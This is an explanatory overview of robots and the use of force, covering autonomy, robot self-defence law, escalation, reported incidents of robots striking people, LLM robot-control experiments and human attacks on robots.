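# Robots and the use of force: autonomy, self-defence and escalation in conflicts with people

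## What do autonomy, self-defence and escalation mean when one side is a robot?

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts physically on them under computer control. The term covers factory arms, humanoids, drones, self-driving vehicles and the wheeled robots that deliver meals along pavements. For decades most robots worked behind factory fences, near trained people. Companies now run them among pedestrians, police forces send them into buildings where someone may be armed, and armies use them as weapons. So people and robots get in each other's way more often, and sometimes one damages or injures the other.

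Lawyers and military analysts describe conflicts between robots and people in terms developed for people and states. A person who defends herself has a life to lose, and a court can later ask her what she believed. A state escalates on its leaders' orders. A robot has no life to lose in this sense, and perhaps nobody chose its last movement, so terms such as "self-defence" only partly apply to it.

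### Autonomy as a scale

Autonomy is the degree to which a robot selects its own actions without a person deciding each one. If a pedestrian stops in front of a delivery robot on a narrow pavement and does not move, what happens next depends on how much autonomy the robot has.

Under remote operation, a person at a distance watches the robot's cameras, steers, and decides whether to wait, go around or edge forward. *DoorDash and Coco deploy robot fleet with remote operators for urban delivery* (Buntz, 2025) reported that DoorDash, an American delivery company, had begun deliveries in Los Angeles and Chicago with remotely piloted robots made by Coco Robotics. *Navigating the Last Mile* (2025), an interview study of the delivery-robot industry, lists signal delay, a limited field of view and inaccurate estimates of distance among the difficulties remote operators face. As a result, an operator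 who means to squeeze past a pedestrian may hit the pedestrian's leg.

Supervised action is further up the scale. The robot drives itself, while a supervisor watches several robots at once and steps in when one has trouble. In the simplest arrangement described by interviewees in *Navigating the Last Mile*, the robot halts and waits for an operator to send a "go" command. In other arrangements, the operator clicks on a destination or draws a path on a map. After the operator's one decision, software makes the many small ones that determine how close the robot comes to pedestrians.

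At the top of the scale, the pedestrian is the only person in the encounter. Software detects an obstacle and selects a response, such as waiting, going round or sounding a signal. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) walked beside commercial delivery robots for a week in each of two districts of Seoul. The robots rarely moved aside. They sounded a car horn or played a polite female voice asking people to let them pass, and people gave way. Cheon and Shin describe their findings as partial, because their paper mainly sets out a fieldwork method, but the pattern suggests that whoever programmed these robots had in effect decided in advance that people would give way.

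Real robots do not stay at one point on the scale. *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets* (Jones, 2026) reported in February 2026 that Coco's next model would run without remote drivers, less than a year after the DoorDash launch. The company called the model "fully autonomous", a description that deserves some caution. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) documents delivery robots that seemed to travel alone while human field operators quietly followed them, which the paper calls "staged autonomy". With large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on text, even a remotely operated robot can select some of its own actions. According to *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of studies that combine robots with LLMs, such a model can translate an operator's general command into detailed movements.

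Researchers have not agreed on a single set of levels of autonomy, and *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) warns that levels written for one environment may not fit another. The word "autonomous" is also ambiguous. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 500 research papers and found that 238 of them used it purely as a label. Among those that stated or implied a meaning, 178 used it for the absence of a human operator, and only three for the robot's own goal-directed involvement in the task. Kim and colleagues treat these as separate quantities because a drone swarm, for example, may do a great deal by itself while its operator also stays busy. In a conflict, people may therefore know that nobody was controlling a robot without knowing how much it could choose.

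### Three situations that share a name

People use "robot self-defence" for situations that have little in common. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson, 2023) offers a simple way to distinguish them by identifying the threat, the protector and the one being protected. The table applies this scheme.

| Situation | Threat | Protector | Under protection | Example |
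|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robot protects a person | A human attacker | The robot | Another person | A care robot seizes the arm of a man who is stabbing its patient |
| A robot protects itself | A human attacker | The robot | The robot | A delivery robot rams a vandal who is kicking it |
| A person defends against a robot | The robot | A person | The same person | A pedestrian kicks a robot that follows close behind at night |

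Zhu and colleagues analyse the pedestrian's case and leave robots as protectors for future work. The best-known definition of robot self-defence concerns the care robot. *A Broad View on Robot Self-Defense* (Cooney, Shiomi and colleagues, 2023) defines the term as a robot's use of force to protect "a person in the robot's care" from an attacker when the physical danger is immediate and safe retreat is impossible. The word "self" is misleading here, since the robot defends somebody else. The paper also reports a survey of public opinion in Japan and the United States.

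Cooney and colleagues explicitly exclude robots that defend only themselves, because people can repair or replace a robot and harm to humans matters more. This is a choice of scope, not a finding. It works well for a delivery robot with a dented lid, but less well when a person depends on the robot. If an attacker disables a robot that stands between him and his victim, she loses her protection, and repairing the robot later will not help her. In that case, the robot defends her by protecting itself, and the danger to her is the reason to allow it.

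### The conditions of self-defence

Self-defence law differs between countries and between American states, but Zhu and colleagues find that two principles underlie the American rules. The defender must reasonably believe that physical harm is imminent, and the response must be proportionate to the threat. Cooney and colleagues add the principle of necessity, which allows a defender to use only as much force as it takes to remove the threat.

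Imminence means that the harm is happening or about to happen. Revenge fails this condition, and so does attacking somebody who might be dangerous next week. For force used before an attack, Cooney and colleagues refer to the "Caroline" test, named after an American steamboat that British forces destroyed in 1837. In the dispute that followed, US Secretary of State Daniel Webster insisted that the danger must leave no choice of means and no time to deliberate.

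Necessity depends on whether the robot has alternatives to force. A robot that could stop an attack by sounding a siren, calling the police or blocking a doorway does not need to strike anyone. Cooney and colleagues concentrate on the hard case in which such measures fail because the attacker and victim are pressed together and the attack is fast. They also require that safe retreat be impossible, which is stricter than the rule for people in most American states, where a person under threat has no duty to retreat.

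Force can be necessary to stop an imminent attack even when no life is at stake. A hammer can be about to hit a robot's camera, and there may be no gentler way to stop it. Proportionality, however, depends on what is at stake, because it compares the harm that force prevents with the harm it causes. When a person is attacked with a knife, there is a life at stake on both sides, but when a vandal attacks an empty delivery robot, force would prevent only property damage and could injure the vandal. According to the summary of the rule that Cooney and colleagues quote, deadly force requires a threat of great bodily harm to a person.

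Zhu and colleagues make the same distinction from the pedestrian's point of view. A robot is property and has no right to self-preservation, so a person may be justified in destroying one even when the threat is fairly minor. The law does protect the owner's interest in the robot, and a human may sometimes defend property against another human, but this does not make the robot itself a victim.

The requirement of a reasonable belief is also hard to apply to a robot. A person who is wrong about the danger may still have acted lawfully if the mistake was reasonable given what she knew and had lived through. When a robot is the protector, the nearest counterpart to her belief is a sensor reading and a threshold that an engineer chose months earlier. A court could examine both, but it would be judging how well the engineer anticipated the situation more than whether anyone's fear was reasonable.

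### Accidental, inadvertent and deliberate escalation

Self-defence concerns whether a particular use of force is justified. Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of the whole conflict, as when shouting turns into blows or a border incident becomes a war. Analysts classify it by what the parties intended.

In *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, Sacks (2023) imagines a naval blockade that can illustrate the types. A state deploys armed uncrewed vessels programmed to attack any foreign vessel that comes within a set distance. A rival state's crewed ships approach.

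- **Accidental escalation** follows from an event that nobody intended. A faulty sensor misjudges the distance, and an uncrewed vessel fires on a ship that never crossed the line.
- **Inadvertent escalation** follows from a deliberate act whose author did not expect the other side to see it as escalatory. The defender switches its vessels to autonomous mode as a purely defensive warning, and the rival takes the switch for preparation to attack and fires first.
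- **Deliberate escalation** is a step that one side takes in the knowledge that it will intensify the conflict. The rival's admiral knows where the line is, expects the vessels to fire and orders the ships across it.

A single quarrel can involve more than one type of escalation. For example, a company fits its delivery robot with a horn as a courtesy, but a man hears the horn as an insult (inadvertent escalation) and kicks the robot over (deliberate escalation). The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Better engineering reduces malfunctions but does little about misunderstandings, which call for clearer signals, and neither will stop somebody who wants a fight.

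### Asimov's three laws

Many people's first idea of how a robot should behave in a conflict comes from fiction. In the short story "Runaround" (1942), Isaac Asimov set out three laws in order of priority:

1. A robot must not injure people, and it must not stand by while they come to harm.
2. A robot must obey the orders of human beings, except where they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, as long as this does not conflict with the First or Second Law.

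Because Asimov's laws rank self-protection below protecting people and obeying orders, a robot attacked by a vandal may drive away, lock its lid or sound an alarm, but it may not hurt him. It must risk destruction to pull a child out of the road, and it must shut down if a person orders it to, even if it will never start again. Asimov's wording does not specify whose orders count, so a thief could shut the robot down as easily as its owner could. On the use of force, this ranking is close to the position that Zhu and colleagues find in American law, where a robot's survival does not weigh against a person's safety.

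Asimov's laws give no clear answer when a robot could protect one person from another, the case that Cooney and colleagues define as robot self-defence. The First Law forbids the robot both to injure the attacker and to let the victim come to harm by standing by. Ranking the laws doesn't resolve the conflict, because both duties belong to the same law.

Asimov wrote stories about how his own laws of robotics go wrong. In "Runaround", a robot with an unusually strong drive to protect itself receives a casually worded order to fetch a chemical from a dangerous place, and it ends up circling the spot, unable to advance or retreat. Cooney and colleagues cite a paper by Haring and others, which similarly argues that the laws, written for fiction meant to entertain, drew attention to the problems with rigid rules, and that robot designers need to go beyond them.

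### How autonomy and strength change a conflict

Speed is the most obvious change. Software can respond before a person has understood what is happening, and Sacks argues that military systems designed for fast decisions are more likely to escalate where a human would hesitate. But autonomy can also slow an encounter down, as when the supervised delivery robot halts and waits for a "go" command. The effect depends on how the designers chose to have the system respond when in doubt.

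Robots and people also find it harder to read each other's intentions. Sacks describes autonomous systems as worse than humans at understanding signals. People have little experience of what a robot's movements mean. Zhu and colleagues imagine a legged robot that bumps into someone at a blind corner and sits down, which its programmers intended as a safe response. The startled person finds the movement unpredictable and feels threatened. Autonomy may make such misreadings worse. According to research that Kim and colleagues review, people tend to regard a remotely operated robot as a tool and an autonomous one as an agent with intentions and goals. So a pedestrian whose path is blocked may see it as a nuisance if the robot is remotely operated, but as a provocation if it is autonomous.

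The more physical power a robot has, the more harm its mistakes can do. Coco's new model can travel at up to 13 miles per hour on streets and bike lanes. Because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, it carries nearly nineteen times as much energy at that speed as at a walking pace of 3 miles per hour. A misjudgement at road speed could therefore break a person's leg instead of bruising an ankle.

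Robots can also replace people who would otherwise be in danger, with uncertain effects on conflict. Sacks expects governments to face weaker political barriers to escalatory operations when fewer of their own soldiers can die. But an owner also has less reason to retaliate for the loss of a machine with nobody aboard. Similarly, a company can let a vandal wreck a delivery robot and charge him for the damage afterwards, whereas no one would ask a human courier to accept being attacked.

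Finally, responsibility spreads across more people. *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*, published by the GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, includes two companies' explanations of crashes that happened two days apart. The chief executive of Serve Robotics said that three sensors had failed at once and that the glass of a bus shelter was hard to see. A vice president of Coco blamed dim light and a remote operator's decision to steer through a shelter. These are the companies' own accounts, but they suggest looking for fault in the equipment in one case and partly in a person's judgement in the other. If a fully autonomous robot knocks someone down, no operator chose that movement, so the injured person will have to look to the people who designed the software, approved it or sent the robot out.

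## How much harm can today's robots do, and have any attacked people?

Unlike armed military robots, robots that work among the public rarely carry weapons. When they hurt somebody, the injury comes from their weight, speed and motor strength. The table gives the figures that Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, publishes for three of its robots. The last column is calculated from the mass and speed.

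| Robot | Type | Mass | Top speed | Strongest joint | Kinetic energy at top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go2 | Four-legged | 15 kg | 3.7 m/s (fastest version) | 45 N·m | 103 joules |
| G1 | Humanoid, 1.3 m tall | 35 kg | 2 m/s | 90 N·m (120 in the research version) | 70 joules |
| H1 | Humanoid, 1.8 m tall | 47 kg | 3.3 m/s | 360 N·m | 256 joules |

Joint torque, in newton-metres (N·m), measures how hard a motor can turn a joint. Dividing it by the length of the limb gives the force at the far end. The G1's lower leg is about 0.3 m long, so a knee torque of 90 N·m produces about 300 newtons at the foot, roughly the weight of 30 kg. The H1's lower leg is 0.4 m long, so its knee torque of 360 N·m produces 900 newtons.

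The G1 weighs only about 340 newtons, so it could not keep up such a push for long before sliding backwards or tipping over. A kick is different because the leg gathers speed before it lands. If the moving part of the leg had an effective mass of 3 kg and travelled at 4 m/s (both illustrative assumptions), it would carry 24 joules of kinetic energy. A body that stopped it within 5 cm would experience an average force of 480 newtons.

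Newer models are stronger. Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) describes a company video in which the H2-X, a humanoid for security and rescue work, kicks in a car door and lifts the front of a vehicle. The promotional video doesn't measure the robot's strength or show how many attempts it needed. At a demonstration in October 2026 the same model failed a side flip and lost part of a leg.

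### Falls and the limits for contact

A humanoid can do more damage by falling on someone than by walking into them. Take a robot of 35 kg, the mass of a G1, whose centre of mass drops 0.7 m, about as far as it can when a robot of that height falls flat. The energy released is mass times gravity times height:

35 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 0.7 m ≈ 240 joules

To find the average force, divide the energy by the distance over which the robot comes to a stop. If a person's body and the robot's shell together give way by 5 cm, the result is:

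240 J ÷ 0.05 m = 4,800 newtons

This force is roughly the weight of half a tonne, applied for an instant. The calculation assumes the person absorbs all the energy. In a real fall, the floor may take some of it, the robot's joints may buckle, and the robot would hit a standing adult before it had fallen the full distance. A small child, or someone already on the ground, would come closer to the worst case. The stopping distance matters as much as the mass. The average force is 2,400 newtons if the robot stops over 10 cm, and 9,600 newtons if it stops over 2.5 cm, as when a hard edge hits bone. The peak force is always higher than the average.

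The best-known limits for contact between robots and people come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016. It covers collaborative robots, which are mostly industrial arms that share an unfenced workspace with people. The limits depend on the body part and the type of contact. When the robot traps a person against something, the limit is 140 newtons for the chest and 110 for the abdomen. These limits double to 280 and 220 newtons when the robot strikes a person who can recoil. The limit for the face is 65 newtons, with no higher allowance for a blow.

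The falling robot's blow is therefore about seventeen times the limit for the chest, and the imagined kick is about twice the limit for the abdomen. Padding could not bring the fall within the limit, because absorbing 240 joules at an average force of 280 newtons would mean slowing the robot over 86 cm, which is further than it fell.

The specification aims to keep contact near the point where pain begins, well below serious injury, so exceeding a limit does not necessarily mean a broken bone. Its pressure limits draw on experiments at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 adults until it hurt. Because the subjects were adults, the limits are a poor guide to what a child can bear.

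In 2025, ISO revised ISO 10218, the general safety standard for industrial robots, and added the specification's contents, including the limits, to its second part. ISO 10218 excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public, so its limits do not apply to a humanoid that performs at a show or greets customers in a shop. Standards bodies are still writing safety rules specifically for humanoids.

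Robert Gruendel, formerly head of product safety at Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, sued the company in a US federal court in November 2025. According to his complaint, impact tests of the Figure 02 robot produced forces twenty times the pain threshold, which he estimated to be more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a gash about 6 mm deep in a steel refrigerator door while an employee stood nearby. Gruendel says that Figure dismissed him in September 2025, days after his most explicit safety warnings. Figure replied that it had dismissed him for poor performance, and that his allegations were falsehoods it would discredit in court.

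These are one party's allegations, and the reason for the dismissal is for the court to decide. The alleged forces are at least physically plausible, since the worked example gives a similar multiple for a robot half as heavy. Gruendel's claim is about power and malfunction, and he does not allege that a robot set out to hurt anyone.

### The videos described as attacks

Video of a robot kicking someone does not show what caused the kick. In a video from December 2025, a G1 robot and a man perform a synchronised combat routine, in which the robot copies human movements, until it kicks him. Global Times' *Unitree responds to Musk-commented G1 robot ‘vicious kick’ video* reports two explanations. Unitree said that it had sold only the hardware and that the buyer had developed the combat program. The blogger who posted the clip blamed a technical delay. If he is right, the robot copied a person's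 movement late.

News media described three incidents in 2026 as attacks or in similar terms. In June they reported that a humanoid robot had kicked a child at a show in Xinjiang, in north-west China. TSN's *В Росії робот влаштував бійку з покупцем*, a later Ukrainian report, places the show in a botanical garden in Urumqi, the regional capital. The robot was demonstrating martial arts close to the crowd when its spinning kick hit a boy in the stomach. He doubled up and fell back among the spectators. The robot staggered, recovered its balance and continued performing.

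A person reportedly operated this robot remotely, but that does not make the operator an attacker. The operator of a performing humanoid typically starts a stored routine and leaves the joints to software, so this operator may have chosen the kick without meaning to hit the boy. TSN describes the blow as accidental, and the way the robot continued is consistent with a routine that did not account for who stood within reach. Mint's *When humanoid robot fell during Kung Fu China demo* (2026) reports a similar earlier incident, in March, when a Unitree robot at a show in Shaanxi Province swung its arms as it spun near the audience and struck a young boy in the face. Both cases suggest that organisers let children stand too close.

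The incident with a developer took place in Shaoxing, in China's Zhejiang province. According to adn Noticias' *¿Ataque de robot humanoide?* (2026), an engineer started the robot's program during a test on 7 September, and within seconds the robot made a series of fast movements towards him, kicked the remote control out of his hand and then made something like a martial-arts bow. Khaama Press' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Engineer During Live Demonstration in China, Raising Safety Concerns* adds that he picked up the remote control, regained control of the robot and had no reported injuries.

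Beyond this, the accounts disagree on basic facts:

- **The maker.** HuffPost Greece's *Ρομπότ «τρελάθηκε» στις δοκιμές* (2026) names Unitree, whereas ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) attributes the robot to researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.
- **The setting.** HuffPost Greece describes security-camera footage from a laboratory, and Khaama Press a public demonstration.
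- **The cause.** According to RT en Español's *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026), a Russian state outlet, the developers blamed faulty feedback in the control system or a badly calibrated motion sensor. Khaama Press writes that neither the developers nor the authorities have announced a cause.

Most of these outlets probably had little more to go on than the same short clip. Таралеж's *Хуманоиден робот заби ритник на оператора си по време на демонстрация*, from a small Bulgarian outlet, notes that the robot continued its routine unchanged after the blow, which suggests a programmed movement and an engineer who stood too close. The closing bow also fits this explanation. A faulty sensor would be a different cause, but neither cause would involve choosing a target. Nothing in the reports supports the idea that the robot meant to disarm the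 man who could stop it, though it may look that way to a viewer. There was still a practical problem, because the engineer was holding the controls within range of the robot's foot and momentarily lost them.

The shop incident in Saratov, Russia, is the only one of the three in which a person provoked the robot first. The shop, Volga Store, keeps a small humanoid called Syoma as a "technical consultant". In the footage, a customer holds out his hand, and when the robot does not take it, he pushes the robot. A few seconds later the robot takes up a fighting stance, punches and kicks, and keeps moving towards him while two employees try to hold it. Charter 97's *В России робот вступил в драку с покупателем магазина* (2026) reports that the robot stopped only when an employee pressed the power button on its back.

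This sequence looks more like retaliation than anything in the Chinese videos, since the robot's movements come after a push and seem to follow a particular man. But there is good reason to doubt the event was genuine. Aktuálně.cz's *Choval se jako opilý. Robot napadl zákazníka, rval se i s personálem* quotes the shop's Instagram announcement, which joked that Syoma was having its emotions restarted and that the customer might have come away with a new iPhone. The shop uses the robot heavily in its advertising, including a video series in which Syoma goes on a date. *Робот устроил драку с людьми в российском магазине* (Jin, 2026) notes that viewers also found it odd that a woman behind the counter stayed calm throughout.

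Even if the customer did not know what the robot would do, somebody else may have controlled it. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026) lists programming, sensors that detect physical contact, and remote intervention as possible explanations. A hidden operator would explain both the pause after the push and the pursuit. A routine that starts on contact would explain the pause, but less easily the pursuit, unless the robot also tracked people. It would make sense to say that the robot decided to attack only if its own software had identified the man and selected the blows as a response to him.

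A robot's command log could distinguish these possibilities, because an operator's signal, a stored routine and a command from the robot's own software would each leave a different trace. None of the reports on the three incidents cites such a log. So there is currently no evidence that a robot decided to attack anyone, although there is evidence that robots have hit people.

### How well language models control robots

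None of these reports identifies an LLM as the controller. But LLMs could give robots much more choice over what to do, because they can interpret camera images, write programs and pick among a robot's abilities. Anthropic, the American company that develops the LLM Claude, has run several experiments on how well LLMs do these tasks. It was testing its own product, though the latest round also included competitors' models.

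In August 2025 Anthropic randomly divided eight of its staff, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four, only one of which could use Claude. Each team had to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with their own software, and finally without human steering. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team six, and that the team with Claude took about half as long on the tasks both completed. Its largest advantage was in connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. Neither team got the robot to retrieve the ball on its own.

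The experiment involved only two teams and lasted one day, so it gives only a rough idea of the benefit. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so the team without it had lost a familiar tool, which may have widened the gap between the teams.

There was also a near-accident that day, when the team with Claude told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. The organiser caught the robot and switched it off before it hit anyone. Anthropic attributes the mistake to human arithmetic. A 15 kg robot at that speed has only about 7.5 joules of kinetic energy, so a collision would probably have caused bruises at worst. The same mistake with a running H1 would involve more than thirty times the energy.

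Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, repeated most of the tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, working almost alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first instruction, and approved commands and the move to each new task. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the model took an average of 9 minutes and 35 seconds over three trials, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without it. However, Opus 4.7 failed to fetch the ball. It could steer the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the start, but it could not correct the ball's course precisely enough. The model saved time by writing software and working out how to use unfamiliar equipment, which is close to what LLMs already do well on a computer.

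*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a broader set of tests in July 2026, separated these skills more carefully. Its main comparison covered twelve models from five providers. The models controlled a robotic arm, a Go2, a G1 and simple simulated devices, mostly in simulation, and the researchers varied how much of the work each model had to do. At one extreme, the model set the force of every motor. In other conditions, it wrote a control program, trained a controller by trial and error, or gave general commands to a neural network that could already make the robot walk or grasp. Most combinations of model and task had at least 35 trials.

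When models had to control the joints directly, none ever got the G1 humanoid to stand up from the ground. With the Go2, the best models could write programs that kept it balanced for nearly two seconds. The simulation was also easier than real life, because Berman and colleagues paused it while a model worked out its next command. Balancing a legged robot in real time requires about 83 commands a second, and current models manage fewer than one every two seconds.

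Slow responses matter less for the arm because it does not fall over. When models moved its hand directly to complete kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 5.5% of attempts. Adding a cursor that identified the object it pointed at and gave the object's distance raised Mythos Preview's success on a subset of ten tasks from 6% to 32%. The models could evidently work out what to do with an object but had trouble locating it.

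Results improved much more when an LLM could supervise a trained controller, a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into arm movements. The controller proposed each step, and the LLM accepted, changed or replaced it. On familiar tasks, though, the controller did better alone than with any LLM supervising it. Performance dropped more with Mythos Preview than with some weaker LLMs because it overruled good proposals too often. On three new tasks that the controller could not do at all, Mythos Preview was the only LLM to solve a sizeable share.

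For navigation, the models steered a simulated Go2 that could already walk through eleven tasks, including mazes and a search for a hidden object. The best score was 54 out of 100. Trials with a real Go2 were too few to give reliable percentages, but they showed what the errors look like in an office. Claude Opus 4.6 detected a small rubbish bin and classified it as out of the way, then walked the robot into it and dragged it for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, detected its target's reflection in a glass door and made the robot charge at the door until someone stopped it. No model the team tried completed a loop of the office corridors.

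Bystanders would have reason to fear such errors, even unintentional ones. If a person had been standing where the bin was, the robot would have walked into her legs while the model reported a clear path.

The models' weakness at moving joints offers less protection than it seems to, because a humanoid with a stored kick routine needs only one command to perform it, and an LLM can send that command as easily as a human operator can. But an LLM cannot yet keep up with the people around the robot. The models in these tests usually took 5 to 15 seconds per turn when they had an image to interpret and did not use extended reasoning. In that time, the person in the image may have walked away and a child may have moved into the same spot.

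## Why do people use force against robots, and when does the law allow it?

Researchers have watched people attack robots on purpose, but no report reliably shows a robot choosing to attack a person. In most documented attacks on robots, the attackers had nothing to fear from the machine. This matters legally because a person's right to damage a robot depends largely on what danger she reasonably believed she was in.

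### Attacks in public places

In *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (2015), Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues studied how children behaved towards a robot in a Japanese shopping centre. Some children repeatedly blocked its path, swore at it and, in the worst cases, kicked and punched it. To find out why, Kanda, Nomura and colleagues interviewed children whose abuse had become serious for *Why do children abuse robots?* (2016). Most were curious about how the robot would react or enjoyed hitting it, and about half believed that it could perceive what they were doing. The children rarely mentioned fear, although children questioned by an adult straight after hitting something may not give their real reasons.

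Adults attack robots too. HitchBOT, a Canadian robot, travelled thousands of miles by asking strangers for lifts until somebody wrecked it. IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* tentatively attributes the damage to adults. Zhu and colleagues mention that police arrested students in 2022 after they damaged a food delivery robot. In February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed the windows of an empty driverless taxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, and set it on fire. Protesters in Los Angeles burned several more Waymo cars in June 2025, during demonstrations against immigration raids. The cars were convenient targets, and perhaps symbols of a company or of authority, but the crowds weren't acting in self-defence.

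Some aggression is a response to what the robot does. *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (2025) describes a talking robot with a female-sounding voice in a cathedral. Its designers had programmed it to end a conversation if visitors kept straying from questions about the building. When it did so with one group, a visitor called it "a whore", although the designers had expected the setting to make people respectful. This is a single incident, and the abuse was only verbal, but it shows that people can feel snubbed by a rule meant to prevent trouble.

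### What people feel about hurting a robot

Older experiments borrowed their method from Stanley Milgram, the American psychologist who in the 1960s told volunteers to give a "learner" what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. When the learner sat in the same room, 40% of volunteers continued to the highest voltage. In a later version with a virtual character as the learner, 17 out of 20 did. Bartneck and Hu (2008), in *Exploring the Abuse of Robots*, put a robot in the learner's place and found that people had fewer concerns about abusing it than about abusing a person. Comparisons with Milgram's results are rough, since his experiment is now famous and some participants may have recognised it. These experiments also concern obedience, whereas the children in the shopping centre acted without orders.

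People who only watch robot abuse are less accepting of it. In *The morality of abusing a robot*, Bartneck and Keijsers (2020) showed participants 16 video clips of abuse, with the same acts directed at a person and at a robot. Participants rated how acceptable, violent and abusive each act was, and whether the abuser intended harm. They found no significant difference between the two in how moral the acts seemed. This suggests that a willingness to hurt robots can exist alongside disapproval of those who do, though it doesn't prove that people regard the two victims as equal.

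The robot's appearance affects how strong that disapproval is. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 201 people to watch one of three 35-second videos. One showed a person breaking the legs off a spider-like robot. The other two showed people kicking, pushing or striking either a simple two-legged robot or a Unitree humanoid. Average self-reported anger was 3.04 for the spider, 4.19 for the two-legged robot and 4.12 for the humanoid. Webcam analysis of facial expressions found the most anger in those who watched the two-legged robot, which participants also rated the eeriest. Participants who saw the spider often discussed the damage as a technical matter, whereas those who saw the more human-like robots tended to condemn the abuser's character.

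The videos differed in the type of violence (breaking off a leg versus knocking a robot over) as well as the robots' shape, so both may have contributed to the difference in anger. If appearance does affect people's anger, it could complicate a genuine case of self-defence, because a bystander who arrives late and sees someone kicking a humanoid may mistake the frightened person for the aggressor.

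### Is autonomy itself threatening?

Fear has played little part in the attacks so far. Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, tested whether a robot's autonomy is enough to make people feel threatened. They showed American participants a video of robots performing various tasks. They told one group that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and the other that the robots could only follow commands.

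The group that watched supposedly autonomous robots rated robots in general as more threatening, had more negative attitudes towards them and was more opposed to robotics research. Złotowski and colleagues distinguished "realistic" threats, to jobs, resources and safety, from threats to human identity and distinctiveness. Both kinds of threat statistically helped explain the negative attitudes, and the realistic threats were often the stronger factor.

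This is good evidence that a description can change how people feel about robots, but weaker evidence about autonomy, because the video combined independence with disobedience. A delivery robot, for example, may choose its whole route and still stop whenever anyone tells it to. A third group, told that the robots were autonomous but always obeyed, would have shown which of the two properties troubled people. The realistic threats included threats to jobs as well as safety, so the result doesn't show that participants expected a robot to injure them. The experiment also gave nobody an opportunity to use force.

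Later experiments suggest that people feel threatened by robots for several reasons. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review, describes an experiment in which 369 people watched videos of robots serving in a café. The robots varied in how human they looked and whether they worked under supervision or entirely alone. People reacted worse to very human-like, highly autonomous robots and were less willing to use them. The experimenters linked this to a sense that human identity was under threat.

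But a threat to identity need not make people hostile. In *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), participants watched a video that led them to believe robots either could or could not have a conscious mind. Those led to believe they could saw a greater threat to human distinctiveness (5.06 against 4.08) and about the same threat to safety (4.21 against 4.33), but they expected to feel more comfortable in a shop or restaurant staffed by robots. So survey measures of the "threat" from robots may not predict well whether people would attack one.

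Fear during an encounter is more relevant to self-defence than a general attitude to robots. In *Safe Spot* (2024), 21 participants met a four-legged robot head-on and at a crossing, with the robot in either a dominant or a submissive posture. Eleven had a worse impression of the dominant version. Four called it intimidating, three scary and one threatening. One participant found the submissive posture dog-like, and so both familiar and potentially threatening. Posture alone changed how much danger people saw, though the physical danger was presumably much the same in both conditions.

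### Reasonable fear of a harmless robot

Under American law, a person who strikes a robot out of fear can be justified even if she was wrong about the robot, as long as her mistake was reasonable. Zhu and colleagues describe such situations with a triple of threat, protector and protected party. Ordinary self-defence is (human, human, self), and defence of a stranger is (human, human, other). Self-defence against a robot is (robot, human, self), a special case of (property, human, self), which also covers self-defence against an animal or a moving object.

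The law counts a robot as property, so it is easy to show that force against one was proportionate, and most of the legal dispute would be about whether the defender's fear was reasonable. Earlier abuse or recent threats can make that fear reasonable even if a bystander would not have been afraid.

Courts also rely on shared understandings of how people behave. In *Rowe v. United States*, Rowe kicked a man and then stepped back, and the man attacked him with a knife. Stepping back restored Rowe's right to defend himself, because people widely recognise it as a sign of withdrawing from a fight. No movement by a robot has such an accepted meaning, and imitating human manners may not give it one. In an experiment that Zhu and colleagues cite, people trusted a robot more when it approached quickly, but trusted a person more when the person approached slowly.

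Zhu and colleagues conclude that the standard for justified force should be lower against a robot than against a person. They argue from general principles, and courts may not accept their argument. It also depends on robots being unfamiliar. Someone who walks past the same delivery robots every morning will find it harder to claim that she reasonably mistook one for an attacker, so the allowance for mistakes should shrink as people get used to robots.

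### A walk home at night

One of Zhu and colleagues' hypothetical cases shows how an encounter can end in force even when both sides act reasonably. The distances and speeds below are illustrative.

1. A woman walks home alone, late and tired, at 1.2 metres per second. A delivery robot comes up behind her on a pavement too narrow for it to pass. Its software keeps it 3 metres back, so as not to crowd her.
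2. She notices a faint sound and slows down. The robot slows down too, because its rule is to keep a constant distance. The rule makes sense, but to her it looks as if something is following her and matching her pace.
3. The pavement widens. The robot calculates that it now has room to overtake on the left, as a considerate cyclist might, and accelerates to 2 metres per second.
4. The gap closes at 0.8 metres per second, so the robot will be level with her in less than four seconds. She hears it speed up. In the dark she can't see what it is carrying or whether anyone is controlling it.
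5. She turns and kicks it over, breaking a camera.

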